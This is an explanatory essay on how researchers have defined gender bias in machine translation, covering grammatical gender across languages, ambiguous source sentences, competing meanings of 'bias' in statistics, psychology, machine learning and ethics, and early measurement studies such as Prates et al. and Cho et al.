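# How gender bias in machine translation has been defined, and why no common definition exists

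## Why translation forces a choice of gender

Machine translation (MT) is the automatic translation of text or speech from one language into another. "Gender bias" in MT refers to several faults in how these systems handle people's gender. A system may refer to a woman as a man, or assign a gender to someone whose gender the original doesn't mention. Computational linguists have published on the subject every year since 2016. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 of their papers in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* and found no consensus on what an unbiased system would be, or on whether anyone could build one.

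The competing definitions all start from the fact that languages differ in what they oblige a speaker to mention. The linguist Roman Jakobson's essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) illustrates this with the sentence "I hired a worker". A Russian translator cannot render it accurately without knowing whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian requires either a masculine or a feminine noun. The translator also needs to know whether the hiring was completed, since the verb form depends on it. An English speaker might find a question about the worker's sex irrelevant or indiscreet, but a Russian speaker has to answer it to form the sentence. The Russian sentence, in turn, leaves open whether it was "a" worker or "the" worker. Jakobson thought that any language can express any experience, and that the real differences between languages lie in what their grammar makes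 compulsory.

### Three groups of languages

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), the first comprehensive review of the field, sorts languages into three groups, following an earlier classification by Stahlberg, Braun and colleagues.

Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, express gender only in a small stock of words, mostly terms for relatives and forms of address (Finnish *sisko*, "sister", and *veli*, "brother"). Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, have words of this kind and gendered pronouns as well. Most English nouns for people, like "teacher" or "friend", fit anyone, though a few pairs like "actor" and "actress" survive. In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, usually masculine or feminine, and the words around the noun change their form to agree with it. One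 sentence shows how much this matters:

| Language | About a man | About a woman | Words that mark gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | O iyi bir arkadaş | O iyi bir arkadaş | None |
| English | He is a good friend | She is a good friend | The pronoun |
| Spanish | Él es un buen amigo | Ella es una buena amiga | Pronoun, article, adjective and noun |

A translator can omit gender when working from Spanish into Turkish, but has to supply it when working from Turkish into English. Translating into Spanish may also require marking it on several words. English sentences without a gendered pronoun can cause the same problem. To translate "A good friend called" into Spanish, a translator has to choose between *un buen amigo* and *una buena amiga*.

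These labels oversimplify a little. Speakers of "genderless" languages can still express gender. Stahlberg and colleagues know of no language without words for femaleness and maleness, and Turkish speakers can add *kız* ("girl") or *erkek* ("man", "male"). *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses five groups instead. It separates Norwegian and Dutch from Spanish, for instance, because the first two sort inanimate nouns by gender but have a single form for most nouns for people. Even within a fully gendered language, words differ in how strongly they force a choice of gender. French *personne* ("person") is feminine whoever the person is, and Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") has no feminine form.

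Translators also need different information for people than for things. A dictionary gives the gender of a noun for a thing. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives the example of an English "it" that becomes *il* in French if it stands for a monkey (*singe*, masculine) and *elle* if it stands for a banana (*banane*, feminine). A translator who knows French and understands the sentence can choose the right pronoun. For a teacher, the translator may also need to know whether that particular person is a woman, and knowing French does not help with that.

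The mismatch between languages is common. In the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of grammatical features, Siewierska's chapter *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns* lists 254 of 378 languages as having no gender distinction in those pronouns. Another chapter, *Number of Genders*, records no grammatical gender system in somewhat over half of 256 languages.

### Ambiguous and unambiguous sources

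In translation, the source is the original text and the target is the translated text. Here, a source is ambiguous if it contains no information about the gender of the person it refers to.

The best-known example comes from Finnish, where the pronoun *hän* can mean either "he" or "she". *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja* means that one person is a doctor and another is a nurse. When Savoldi and colleagues ran the two sentences through DeepL and Google Translate on 20 February 2025, the output was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse". The Finnish neither supports nor contradicts these pronouns, and "She is a doctor. He is a nurse" would have been just as faithful. It is therefore hard to call the "he" a mistranslation in the ordinary sense. People object to the combination of the two pronouns because it follows a familiar stereotype about who does which job.

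An unambiguous source states or implies the person's gender. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested systems on English sentences such as "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen". Readers infer that "she" is the baker (linguists call this coreference resolution), so a Spanish translator would write *la panadera*. Google Translate made a clear error by writing *el panadero*, a male baker, and then using *ella* ("she"), which no longer referred to anyone in the sentence.

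The English in that sentence gives no clue to the janitor's gender, and the Spanish output made the janitor masculine as well. Because a sentence can make one person's gender clear but not another's, a fair judgement of the translation has to treat the two people separately.

The boundary between the two kinds of source is not always sharp. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) says a human translator would infer from "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy" that the doctor is female. That is probably the more likely reading, but "she" could be the nurse. In earlier studies that Stanovsky and colleagues cite, people agreed roughly 95% of the time on who the pronoun referred to in sentences of this type. Savoldi and colleagues nonetheless warn that such sentences are open to more than one interpretation. Ambiguity also depends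 on how much text the system receives. A novel may make a surgeon's gender clear on page one, but the source is ambiguous if the system receives only a single sentence from page forty.

Some languages also mark the speaker's gender. "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureux* in French if a man says it and *je suis heureuse* if a woman does, as Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) point out in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*. In Russian, the verb can mark the speaker's gender. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives the example "I wrote a message", which has one past-tense form for a man and another for a woman. Berg (2023), in *Gender marking in the first-person singular*, searched the grammars of more than 1,750 languages, questioned native speakers of 25 others, and found 115 languages that mark the speaker's gender somewhere. Berg notes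 that this looks redundant, since people in conversation can nearly always tell the speaker's sex. An MT system often cannot tell it from a line of text.

This case differs from the Finnish one in a way that matters for the definitions, because the Finnish doctor is invented for a test sentence and has no gender to get wrong, while the woman who says she is happy is a real person. She knows that *heureux* is wrong, even though no reader could have known it from the English sentence.

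### Human translators have the same problem

In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, a dinner guest praises the meal by asking, "Same cook I suppose, Maxim?" The book never reveals the cook's gender. *Is cook 'der Koch' or 'die Köchin'?* (Nissen, 1994) compares five published translations of the line, drawing on a collection by the linguist Mario Wandruszka. The French, Portuguese and German translators made the cook a woman (*la même cuisinière*, *a mesma cozinheira*, *dieselbe Köchin*), while the Italian and Spanish translators made the cook a man (*lo stesso cuoco*, *el mismo cocinero*).

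Nissen's explanation in 1994 was that the Italian and Spanish translators apparently thought a cook in a noble English house was more likely to be a man. Nissen's later article, *Aspects of translating gender*, left open whether the translators lacked knowledge of English manors or were following expectations from their own societies. This caution seems right, since the translations alone cannot show what the translators were thinking.

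The target language does not explain which gender translators choose. For Bernard Shaw's phrase "one of my secretaries", the French and German translators chose a man and the Spanish translator chose a woman, the reverse of what happened with the cook. Nissen also found a romance in which a caterer's "staff" became female employees (*empleadas*) in the edition for Spain and *empleados* in the edition for Mexico. The Mexican wording does not necessarily mean that the staff are all men, because a Spanish masculine plural can also refer to a mixed group.

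Human translators have resources that a sentence-by-sentence system lacks. They can read the rest of the book, write to the author, or sometimes find a wording that assigns no gender. The French translator of *Naked Came the Stranger* had to decide whether the stranger was a man or a woman, and had a cover photograph of a girl as a guide. Some translators have also proposed rules for choosing a gender. Nissen reports a 1982 suggestion that translators render the masculine German *Hutmacher* ("hatmaker") as the feminine Spanish *sombrerera*, because most hatmakers in Spain were women. Nissen accepts this for job advertisements but doubts it for literature, where the culture of the original should count for more.

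### How a system arrives at one answer

MT systems learn from text, and the technology has gone through three generations in little more than a decade. Statistical systems used parallel text (documents paired with their translations) to estimate how often a phrase in one language corresponds to a phrase in another. Neural systems also learn from parallel text, but train a single network to predict the translation piece by piece. Large language models learn mostly from text that isn't paired with translations, and translation is one of many tasks they can perform after further training.

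Commercial translation services are now moving to large language models. In September 2026, 石井 reported in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* that Google Translate's Android app in Japan let users choose between a "classic" text model and one based on Gemini, Google's large language model.

All three generations pick up the patterns in the text. Vanmassenhove and colleagues examined ten datasets from the proceedings of the European Parliament, a standard source of parallel text, and found that women had spoken 32 to 33% of the sentences. When a sentence gives no clue to the speaker's gender, a system trained on such text tends to use the statistically most likely form.

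That last step can make an imbalance larger. Suppose that, for the Finnish sentence about the doctor, a system assigns "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. If it always outputs the most likely wording, it will write "he" every time. Many systems use beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step. The 2021 review by Savoldi and colleagues reports a proof that beam search favours the more frequent pronouns, which are usually masculine. Sampling, in which the system draws words at random according to their probabilities, does not have this skew, but a user who entered the same sentence twice might get two different genders.

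A neural system usually writes a translation from left to right, so a wrong form early in a sentence can lead to more errors after it. Live speech makes this harder. In Google's tests, the version of Google Translate's speech feature released on 2 December 2026 began its translated audio after 1.83 seconds, according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026). At that speed, a system might have to choose a male or female form of "baker" before the speaker says "she".

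Google Translate and DeepL avoid the choice for simple sentences by showing both forms. This becomes unwieldy when a sentence mentions several people. "The professor helped the kid" has four Spanish versions if each person can be masculine or feminine, and nine if one adds the new forms *profesore* and *niñe*, which some speakers use for non-binary people. A system that returns a single translation into a language like Spanish normally has to pick one version.

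Anyone who calls the system's choice of gender biased is comparing it with a reference standard. For the baker, the source text provides that standard, and for the woman who is happy, her gender does. For the Finnish doctor, neither is available. Researchers could compare the system's pronouns with an equal split between "he" and "she", or with the share of women among doctors. The second option also requires deciding whether to count doctors in Finland or in the country where people will read the translation. The same output can look biased by one of these standards and unbiased by another.

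## What "bias" meant before it reached machine translation (1920s to 2017)

Computational linguists borrowed the word "bias" from other fields. By 2016, statisticians, psychologists, machine-learning researchers and computer ethicists all had technical uses for it, but they differed on whether bias meant a departure from something and, if so, from what.

The word originally meant a slant. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it to the Old French *biais* and to the game of bowls, in which players roll balls weighted on one side so that they curve. The curve is part of the game, and the word implied no criticism. It is still neutral in electronics, where it refers to setting the point around which part of a circuit operates, as Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) mention in *From Bias to Positionality*.

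### The distance between an estimate and the truth

Ghosh and Wilson suggest, with a "possibly", that the statistical meaning began with Ronald Fisher, whose founding papers on estimation date from the 1920s. A statistician who wants to know some fixed quantity, such as the share of women among a country's doctors, usually has only a sample to go on. An estimator is a rule for turning the sample into a guess. If θ is the true value and θ̂ is the estimate, then

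bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average of the estimates that the rule would give over all the samples one might draw. Bias in this sense belongs to the rule. A single estimate can be badly wrong even though the rule is unbiased, because its errors in opposite directions cancel out on average.

Suppose that 40% of the doctors in a large health service are women, and that a researcher estimates that share from four doctors picked at random. The obvious rule is to report the share of women among the four. This averages 40% over all possible samples, so its bias is zero. Another rule is to add one imaginary woman and one imaginary man to the sample before working out the share. A sample contains 1.6 women on average, so the average estimate under this rule is (1.6 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 43.3%, which is a bias of 3.3 percentage points.

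The biased rule is more accurate here. With four doctors, the obvious rule can only give 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and it gives zero about 13% of the time, when the sample contains no women. The imaginary pair pulls such extreme estimates towards the middle. Statisticians often measure accuracy by the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It equals the variance of the estimates plus the square of the bias, which comes to 0.06 for the obvious rule and 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028 for the biased one. Taking square roots, the typical error falls from about 24 percentage points to about 17. The biased rule would be less accurate than the obvious one if women made up less than about 13% of the doctors, or more than about 87%.

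A bias like this does not imply that anyone is at fault or has been harmed. The researcher accepts a small systematic error in exchange for estimates that vary less. In wider scientific use, however, the word took on negative connotations. Ghosh and Wilson describe how terms such as "sampling bias" and "researcher bias" turned the gap between expected and true values into something researchers should eliminate.

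The formula only works if there is a true value to subtract, and the Finnish sentence about the doctor does not supply one.

### Rules of thumb and the errors they cause

Psychologists use "bias" for a kind of mistake. Their usage owes most to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied how people judge probabilities when they can't calculate them. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to replace a hard question about probability with an easier one. They compared this to the way people judge distance. An object that looks blurred is usually further away than one that looks sharp, so sharpness is a useful guide. But people who rely on this heuristic overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air, and these predictable errors are biases.

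One heuristic is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In a typical text, K comes third twice as often as first. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "bake". Paying people for accuracy had no effect in a variant of the task.

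Another experiment in the same article happens to be about counting men and women. Participants heard lists of 39 names. Two lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Some participants wrote down as many names as they could, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. The other 99 participants judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

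Canadian undergraduates later made the same mistake with lists of 13 men and 13 women. When the men and women were equally famous, or equally obscure, the students estimated similar numbers of each. So fame caused the error, and there was no sign of a general tendency to overcount men.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people judge what someone is likely to be by how well the person fits a stereotype. They described a shy and tidy man called Steve and asked people about his probable occupation. People ranked a list of occupations in the same order whether they were judging how probable each one was or how closely Steve resembled its typical member. Judging by resemblance ignores how common each occupation is. There are many more farmers than librarians, which should raise the probability that Steve is a farmer, even though a shy, tidy man sounds more like a librarian.

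To measure this neglect, they gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told one set of participants that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another set the opposite. Before anyone reads a sketch, the odds of "engineer" are 70 to 30 in the first condition and 30 to 70 in the second, so the first odds are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times the second. Under Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability in the light of evidence, the same sketch multiplies both odds by the same amount, so the ratio should stay at 5.44. For example, a sketch that fits engineers four times as well as lawyers should put the probability of "engineer" at about 90% in the first condition and 63% in the second.

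The two groups gave nearly the same answers. They did so even for "Dick", whose description was designed to give no clue to his profession, and both groups put the probability at 50%. Participants who read no description correctly answered 70% or 30%.

A translation system can make the opposite mistake. The participants neglected the overall proportions in favour of the description. A system that turns a baker into *el panadero* although the source calls the baker "she" neglects the description in favour of what is most frequent in its data. (Researchers would later use the vocabulary of shortcuts for errors of this type.)

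The psychologists needed a correct answer before they could call a response biased. For the famous names, that answer was a count, but for the engineers it came from probability theory. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, objected in the 1990s that probability theory doesn't provide a single norm for such problems. On one long-standing view, a probability is a relative frequency in a long series of events, so it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one particular man is an engineer. On this view, people whose answers violate Bayes' rule haven't made an error, because the rule doesn't apply to the question. Gigerenzer also argued that many of the errors disappear when experimenters ask about frequencies instead, such as how many out of 100 people who fit a description are engineers.

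Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and ignored critical evidence, and that judgements of frequency are also open to large and systematic biases. The famous-names experiment supports their claim about frequency. Participants only had to compare two numbers, 19 and 20, so the correct answer did not depend on a view of probability. Gigerenzer's point about norms is stronger against the engineers and lawyers problem, where calling the answers biased does depend on such a view. The Finnish doctor example is closer to that problem than to the list of names, because a person has to choose a norm before calling the pronoun an error.

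A bias of this kind is not a moral failing. Tversky and Kahneman considered heuristics generally useful, and they found that trained researchers made similar errors. Experienced research psychologists, for instance, trusted results from small samples too much.

### What a learner adds to its examples

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in machine learning as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). A program without any bias in this sense would be useless.

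A program learning how Spanish adjectives change with gender might have seen only three sentences meaning that someone is tired: *María está cansada*, *Ana está cansada* and *Pedro está cansado*. One rule that fits them is that names ending in -a take the feminine form. Another is that María and Ana take the feminine and every other name takes the masculine. The two rules give different forms for Lucía, and the examples cannot determine which is correct, because for any rule that fits them and makes Lucía feminine, another fits them equally well and makes her masculine. A program that gave equal weight to every consistent rule would therefore be evenly split on every new name and could only repeat what it had seen.

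To get any further, the program needs a preference among the rules, such as favoring shorter ones. This preference is its inductive bias ("induction" is reasoning from examples to a general rule). It produces the right answer for Lucía and the wrong one for Luca, an Italian man's name. An inductive bias may or may not suit a task, but a program can't learn a general rule from examples without one.

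*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) extends this neutral usage to what programs learn about people. It treats bias as prior information, which any intelligent system needs and which is harmful only in some cases. A longer draft from 2016 reserves the word "prejudice" for unacceptable bias.

This idea is looser than Mitchell's. Mitchell's bias is whatever a learner relies on besides its examples, whereas Caliskan and colleagues studied associations that a program learns from its examples. Those associations become prior information once a developer builds the result into another program.

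The programs in question produce word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar surroundings get similar lists. Caliskan and colleagues used an existing embedding called GloVe, with 300 numbers per word, based on about 840 billion words of text from the web. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The gender association of a word *w* is then

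s(w) = average cosine of w with female words − average cosine of w with male words

where the female words include "woman", "sister" and "she", and the male words include "man", "brother" and "he". A positive score means that *w* lies closer to the female words.

The Word Embedding Association Test compares these scores for two sets of words, such as terms from mathematics and terms from the arts. The effect size, which cannot exceed 2, is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers regroup the words into two equal sets in other ways and count how often the difference is at least as large.

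Caliskan and colleagues modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words into categories. In an earlier online study with 38,797 participants, people associated female names with family and male names with careers, with an effect size of 0.72. The embedding had the same association, with an effect size of 1.81. It also placed female words closer to the arts, and male words closer to mathematics (1.06) and science (1.24). Caliskan and colleagues note in the draft that the figures for people and for the embedding are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" in the new test are words.

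The associations also matched facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in it, according to 2015 US labour statistics. For 50 first names that both men and women have, the equivalent correlation, using the 1990 US census, was 0.84. Caliskan and colleagues call these associations "veridical", meaning that they reflect how things are. They describe others as morally neutral, such as the association between flowers and pleasantness, or morally troubling, such as that between African American names and unpleasantness.

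In the draft, Caliskan and colleagues also tested Google Translate. It translated the Turkish *O bir doktor. O bir hemşire* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", and it produced the same two sentences from Finnish in 2025. When they tried all 50 occupations, it translated most with "he" and about a quarter with "she". The gender association of the occupation word in the embedding predicted the pronoun almost perfectly.

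They preferred to leave such associations in embeddings rather than remove them, and to control how a system acts on them, much as a person can know a stereotype and choose not to follow it. In their words, "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A program that rates job applicants should not use the link between gender and occupation, but a historian would need that link to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

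This defence works better for the embedding than for the translations. A correlation of 0.90 means that occupations with more women tend to have stronger female associations in the embedding. The translations can still use pronouns in the wrong proportions, because a system that always picks the likeliest wording exaggerates the majority. The statistics also describe American workers, although the sentence being translated is Turkish.

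### Discrimination that is systematic and unfair

Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the word an explicitly moral meaning in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They count a system as biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. Ghosh and Wilson call the paper the first work to address bias in computer systems explicitly, and Savoldi and colleagues base their definition of a biased translation model on Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition.

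Friedman and Nissenbaum count discrimination as bias only if it is both systematic and unfair. They give the example of software that advises a lender. If it turns down people with a long record of missed payments, it is not biased, because it discriminates systematically but on reasonable grounds. If it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, it is biased. If a random glitch makes it turn down one applicant, that applicant is treated unfairly, but the software is not biased, because the error is not systematic.

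Both conditions matter in translation. If a system always uses the masculine *il* for a banana in French, where the noun is feminine, it makes a systematic gender error. But it treats nobody unfairly, so the error is not bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. If a system turns every "I am happy" into *je suis heureux*, women have to correct the sentence and men do not. That is also systematic, and there is a good case that it is unfair, though someone could reply that the system had no way of knowing who was writing. The definition does not settle that argument. It also allows for bias without any error, as may be the case with the Finnish doctor and nurse.

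Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by where they come from. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes outside the system. The small share of women's speech in the European Parliament datasets is an example, since it reflects who got elected. Savoldi and colleagues point to subtler cases in everyday wording. In one collection of English texts, the linguist Suzanne Romaine found 155 phrases like "lady doctor" or "woman doctor" and only 14 of "male doctor". Writers who add "lady" for women and nothing for men treat the plain word as masculine, and a system trained on their texts can learn to do the same.

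Technical bias comes from the way developers build and test a system. A neural translation system has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers into a sentence in the target language. Developers of a system for many languages can use one shared encoder and decoder, or give each language its own. They might choose the shared design for reasons unrelated to gender, but Savoldi and colleagues cite experiments by Costa-jussà and colleagues in which it retained less information about gender from the source, which made feminine forms less likely in the output.

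Emergent bias arises when people use a finished system, often in circumstances its designers did not plan for. A company might build a translation system for news reports, which seldom use the first person, and later offer it for private messages, where sentences like "I am happy" are common. A tendency to translate the speaker's words in the masculine, which hardly mattered for news, would then affect women every day. Changes in language could have a similar effect. A system that offers only *amigo* and *amiga* for "friend" has no form for a Spanish speaker who has started to use *amigue*.

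Savoldi and colleagues regard these three sources as points on a continuum, and real cases tend to mix them. Men's dominance of parliamentary speech is a pre-existing bias, but the decision to train a system on that speech is a source of technical bias. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Balancing the number of male and female speakers in a dataset would not remove phrases like "lady doctor", which speakers of either sex may use.

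### What each meaning uses as its standard

| Field | Standard of comparison | Does "biased" mean that something is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | The true value of a quantity | No, and a biased estimator may be more accurate |
| Psychology | The correct answer, from a count or from probability theory | Yes, an error of judgement, though not a moral one |
| Machine learning (Mitchell) | None | No, since learning is impossible without bias |
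| Machine learning (Caliskan and colleagues) | None for bias, but a moral judgement for prejudice | Only in some uses |
| Computer ethics | Fair treatment of people and groups | Yes, a moral wrong |

Murray-Rust and colleagues write that bias is fundamentally a deviation from a standard, and that people who use the word often leave the standard unstated. This definition fits the meanings from statistics, psychology and ethics, but not Mitchell's, which involves no standard. This difference is one reason a machine-learning researcher and an ethicist can misunderstand each other when discussing whether to remove bias.

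A statistician could not call the single output "He is a doctor. She is a nurse" biased, and would need many translations and an agreed true share to compare them with before calling the system biased. For Caliskan and colleagues, the pronouns show that the system has absorbed an association, and whether that is objectionable depends on what people use the system for. To call the system biased under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, one must argue that the pattern treats some people unfairly.

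Researchers in artificial intelligence borrowed these meanings and mixed them. Savoldi and colleagues describe how the field drew on the psychology of heuristics and came to think of bias as divergence from an ideal or expected value, which is close to the statistician's formula. This mixture makes it easy to measure bias in one sense and report it in another. If researchers expect a system to write "she" in 50% of sentences and find that it does so in 25%, they have measured a gap of 25 percentage points. To call the system unfair, they also need to explain why 50% was the right expectation and who is worse off because of the gap.

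## The masculine default and its distance from an expected share (2004 to 2020)

The first studies of gender errors in MT were about grammar, so they did not need an expected share. In 2004, Frank and colleagues examined English-to-German translations by hand. According to the 2021 review by Savoldi and colleagues, the 2004 study attributed the errors to the systems' lack of linguistic competence. The systems recovered too little of the English syntax and meaning to make the German words agree in gender.

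Thurmair (2006) also treated gender as a matter of analysing the sentence properly. The correct German translation of "Anna Frank was a teacher" uses the feminine noun *Lehrerin*, so a system has to recognise "Anna Frank" as a woman's name. Thurmair's remedy was a component that identifies names, which would also help with the German sentence *Peter Maurer war Maurer* ("Peter Maurer was a bricklayer"), where the first *Maurer* is a surname and the second is a trade. On this view, using a masculine noun for Anna Frank is the same sort of error as translating the surname Maurer as "Bricklayer". Each wrong form is an error by itself, so it doesn't matter whether systems turn women into men more often than the reverse.

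### From grammar to inequality

The historian of science Londa Schiebinger (2014) gave the fault a social meaning. Spanish newspapers had interviewed her in Madrid, and when she ran the text through Google Translate, the English repeatedly referred to her as "he". In Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*, she recalls "he thinks", "he says" and occasionally "it wrote". Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun, so *dice* can mean "he says", "she says" or "it says", and an English translation has to supply one. Savoldi and colleagues note, however, that the article contained several feminine references to her. A system that used them could have written "she", so Frank and colleagues might have called this a lack of competence too.

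Schiebinger, in *Nature*, instead compared the masculine default to products that engineers and scientists design around men. Seat belts do not accommodate breast tissue, and researchers are more likely to test medicines on male animals than on female ones. She argued that women pay taxes and buy products, and should not be short-changed. She thought Google Translate wrote "he" because "he" is more common than "she" on the web, and she did not accuse anyone of deliberate discrimination. *Machine Translation*, a case study for her project Gendered Innovations, extended the complaint to another system, Systran.

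In the summer of 2012, Schiebinger put the problem to Google and several language-processing experts at a workshop at Harvard. They listened for about 20 minutes and said, "We can fix that!" She welcomed a fix, but she wanted researchers to consider gender from the start of a project so that engineers would not keep "retrofitting for women". Savoldi and colleagues revisited that promise in their 2025 review and concluded that a definitive solution was still missing. They report that large language models also default to masculine forms.

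In her explanation, Schiebinger cited the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns in American English books, which peaked at 4 to 1 in the 1960s and was about 2 to 1 more recently. She complained in the interview that Google Translate did not account for this change. But a system that always picks the most likely wording, and has no other clue, will write "he" at either ratio, so more balanced training text won't necessarily make the translations more balanced.

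In a set of slides, Schiebinger made a similar point about image search, using employment figures. A search for "CEO" returned 11% women, although women were 27% of chief executives in the United States. She objected that the results exaggerated the imbalance. A majority of men in the results was to be expected, because most chief executives were men.

### More "he" than the workforce explains

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) made this kind of comparison for translation in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They took 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and put each into a sentence meaning "he/she is a ..." in 12 languages that let them avoid marking gender, including Hungarian, Finnish, Turkish, Japanese, Swahili and Chinese. They then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns.

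Averaged over all languages and occupations, 58.9% of the translations had a masculine pronoun, 11.8% a feminine one and 15.9% a neutral one. In the remaining 13%, the researchers could not extract a pronoun. The languages differed a great deal. "He" appeared in 88% of the translations from Malay, "she" appeared in almost none from Japanese, and more than half of those from Basque were neutral. The researchers also tried 21 adjectives. "Shy" produced "she" slightly more often than "he", while "guilty" never produced "she", though each adjective had only about a dozen translations.

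Prates and colleagues assumed that a translation system "should reflect at most the inequality existent in society", not that it should use masculine and feminine pronouns equally. They counted a system as biased if it used masculine pronouns more often than the share of men in an occupation would justify. They chose this standard partly to answer the objection that masculine pronouns merely describe fields where few women work, which they accepted would weaken the case for changing the system. When they tested this, they found that women made up 35.9% of US workers in the average occupation on their list, about three times the share of feminine pronouns.

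The gap varied between fields. The last column of this table, calculated from their figures, excludes translations with a neutral pronoun or no pronoun.

| Field | Women among US workers | "She" in all translations | "She" where the translation had "he" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 25.0% | 36.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 72.2% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| Life, physical and social science | 47.4% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
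| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4.0% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 8.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison between 11.8% and 35.9% overstates the problem somewhat, because neutral pronouns lower the percentage of "she" even though they are not masculine. Among translations with "he" or "she", the feminine share was 16.6%, still less than half the workforce figure. In construction and repair work, the percentage of "she" was higher than the percentage of women in the jobs, so the system was not biased towards men in those fields by the definition that Prates and colleagues used.

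They also reported no correlation between women's share of an occupation and the frequency of feminine pronouns, but in their own figures the two percentages have a correlation of about 0.75 across the 22 fields. Healthcare and education had the most "she", as expected, but the percentages were far below women's share of those workforces. The pronouns therefore roughly followed the ranking of fields by their share of women, with a large shift towards "he".

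An average can hide both patterns. "She" made up 38% of the gendered pronouns in translations from Finnish and 37% in those from Hungarian, close to women's 35.9% share of the workforce. Judged by those totals alone, translations from these languages would meet the standard, even if the system had given "she" to the wrong occupations.

A test sentence can easily stop being ambiguous, as one of the study's examples also shows. Prates and colleagues illustrate their method with the Hungarian *ő egy ápolónő*, which Google Translate rendered as "she's a nurse". The ending *-nő* means "woman", so *ápolónő* refers to a female nurse and "she" was the correct translation.

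### Parity, and why more "she" can be worse

In *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) built a test for Korean, which Prates and colleagues had left out, and chose a different standard. When a sentence doesn't indicate gender, they wanted translations to use neutral wording, or else to use each gender as equally as possible (parity).

Their sentences combine a gender-neutral expression for a person with one of 735 occupations or 324 words and phrases of praise or criticism, such as "kind". Each sentence comes in four versions, with an informal or a formal expression for the person and with or without a polite ending, which makes 4,236 sentences in all. For any set of sentences, the score is

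P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

where p_w, p_m and p_n are the proportions of translations with feminine, masculine and neutral wording. If every translation is neutral, P is 1. If all of them are masculine, or all of them are feminine, it is 0. An even split between "he" and "she" scores √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5, which is the most a system can achieve without neutral wording.

Cho and colleagues averaged this score over seven overlapping sets of sentences to get their translation gender bias index. Despite the name, a higher index means less bias. Google Translate scored 0.299, Naver's Papago 0.250 and Kakao's translator 0.118. On occupations alone, Google Translate used feminine wording in 6.9% of sentences, neutral wording in 0.06% and masculine wording in the remaining 93.04%. Its score for occupations was therefore √(0.069 × 0.9304 + 0.0006), or about 0.25. An even split between masculine and feminine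 would score 0.5, only twice as high. The square root raises the score. Cho and colleagues chose it to make the penalty for gendered pronouns milder, because most systems of the time produced them.

The formal sentences had the most lopsided results. Instead of a pronoun, they use *ku salam* ("the person"), which has a neutral English equivalent. Google Translate used neutral wording in 0.3% of the formal sentences and feminine wording in none of them, compared with feminine wording in 20% of the informal sentences. Cho and colleagues cautiously suggest that formal texts such as news articles and technical reports tend to associate occupations with men.

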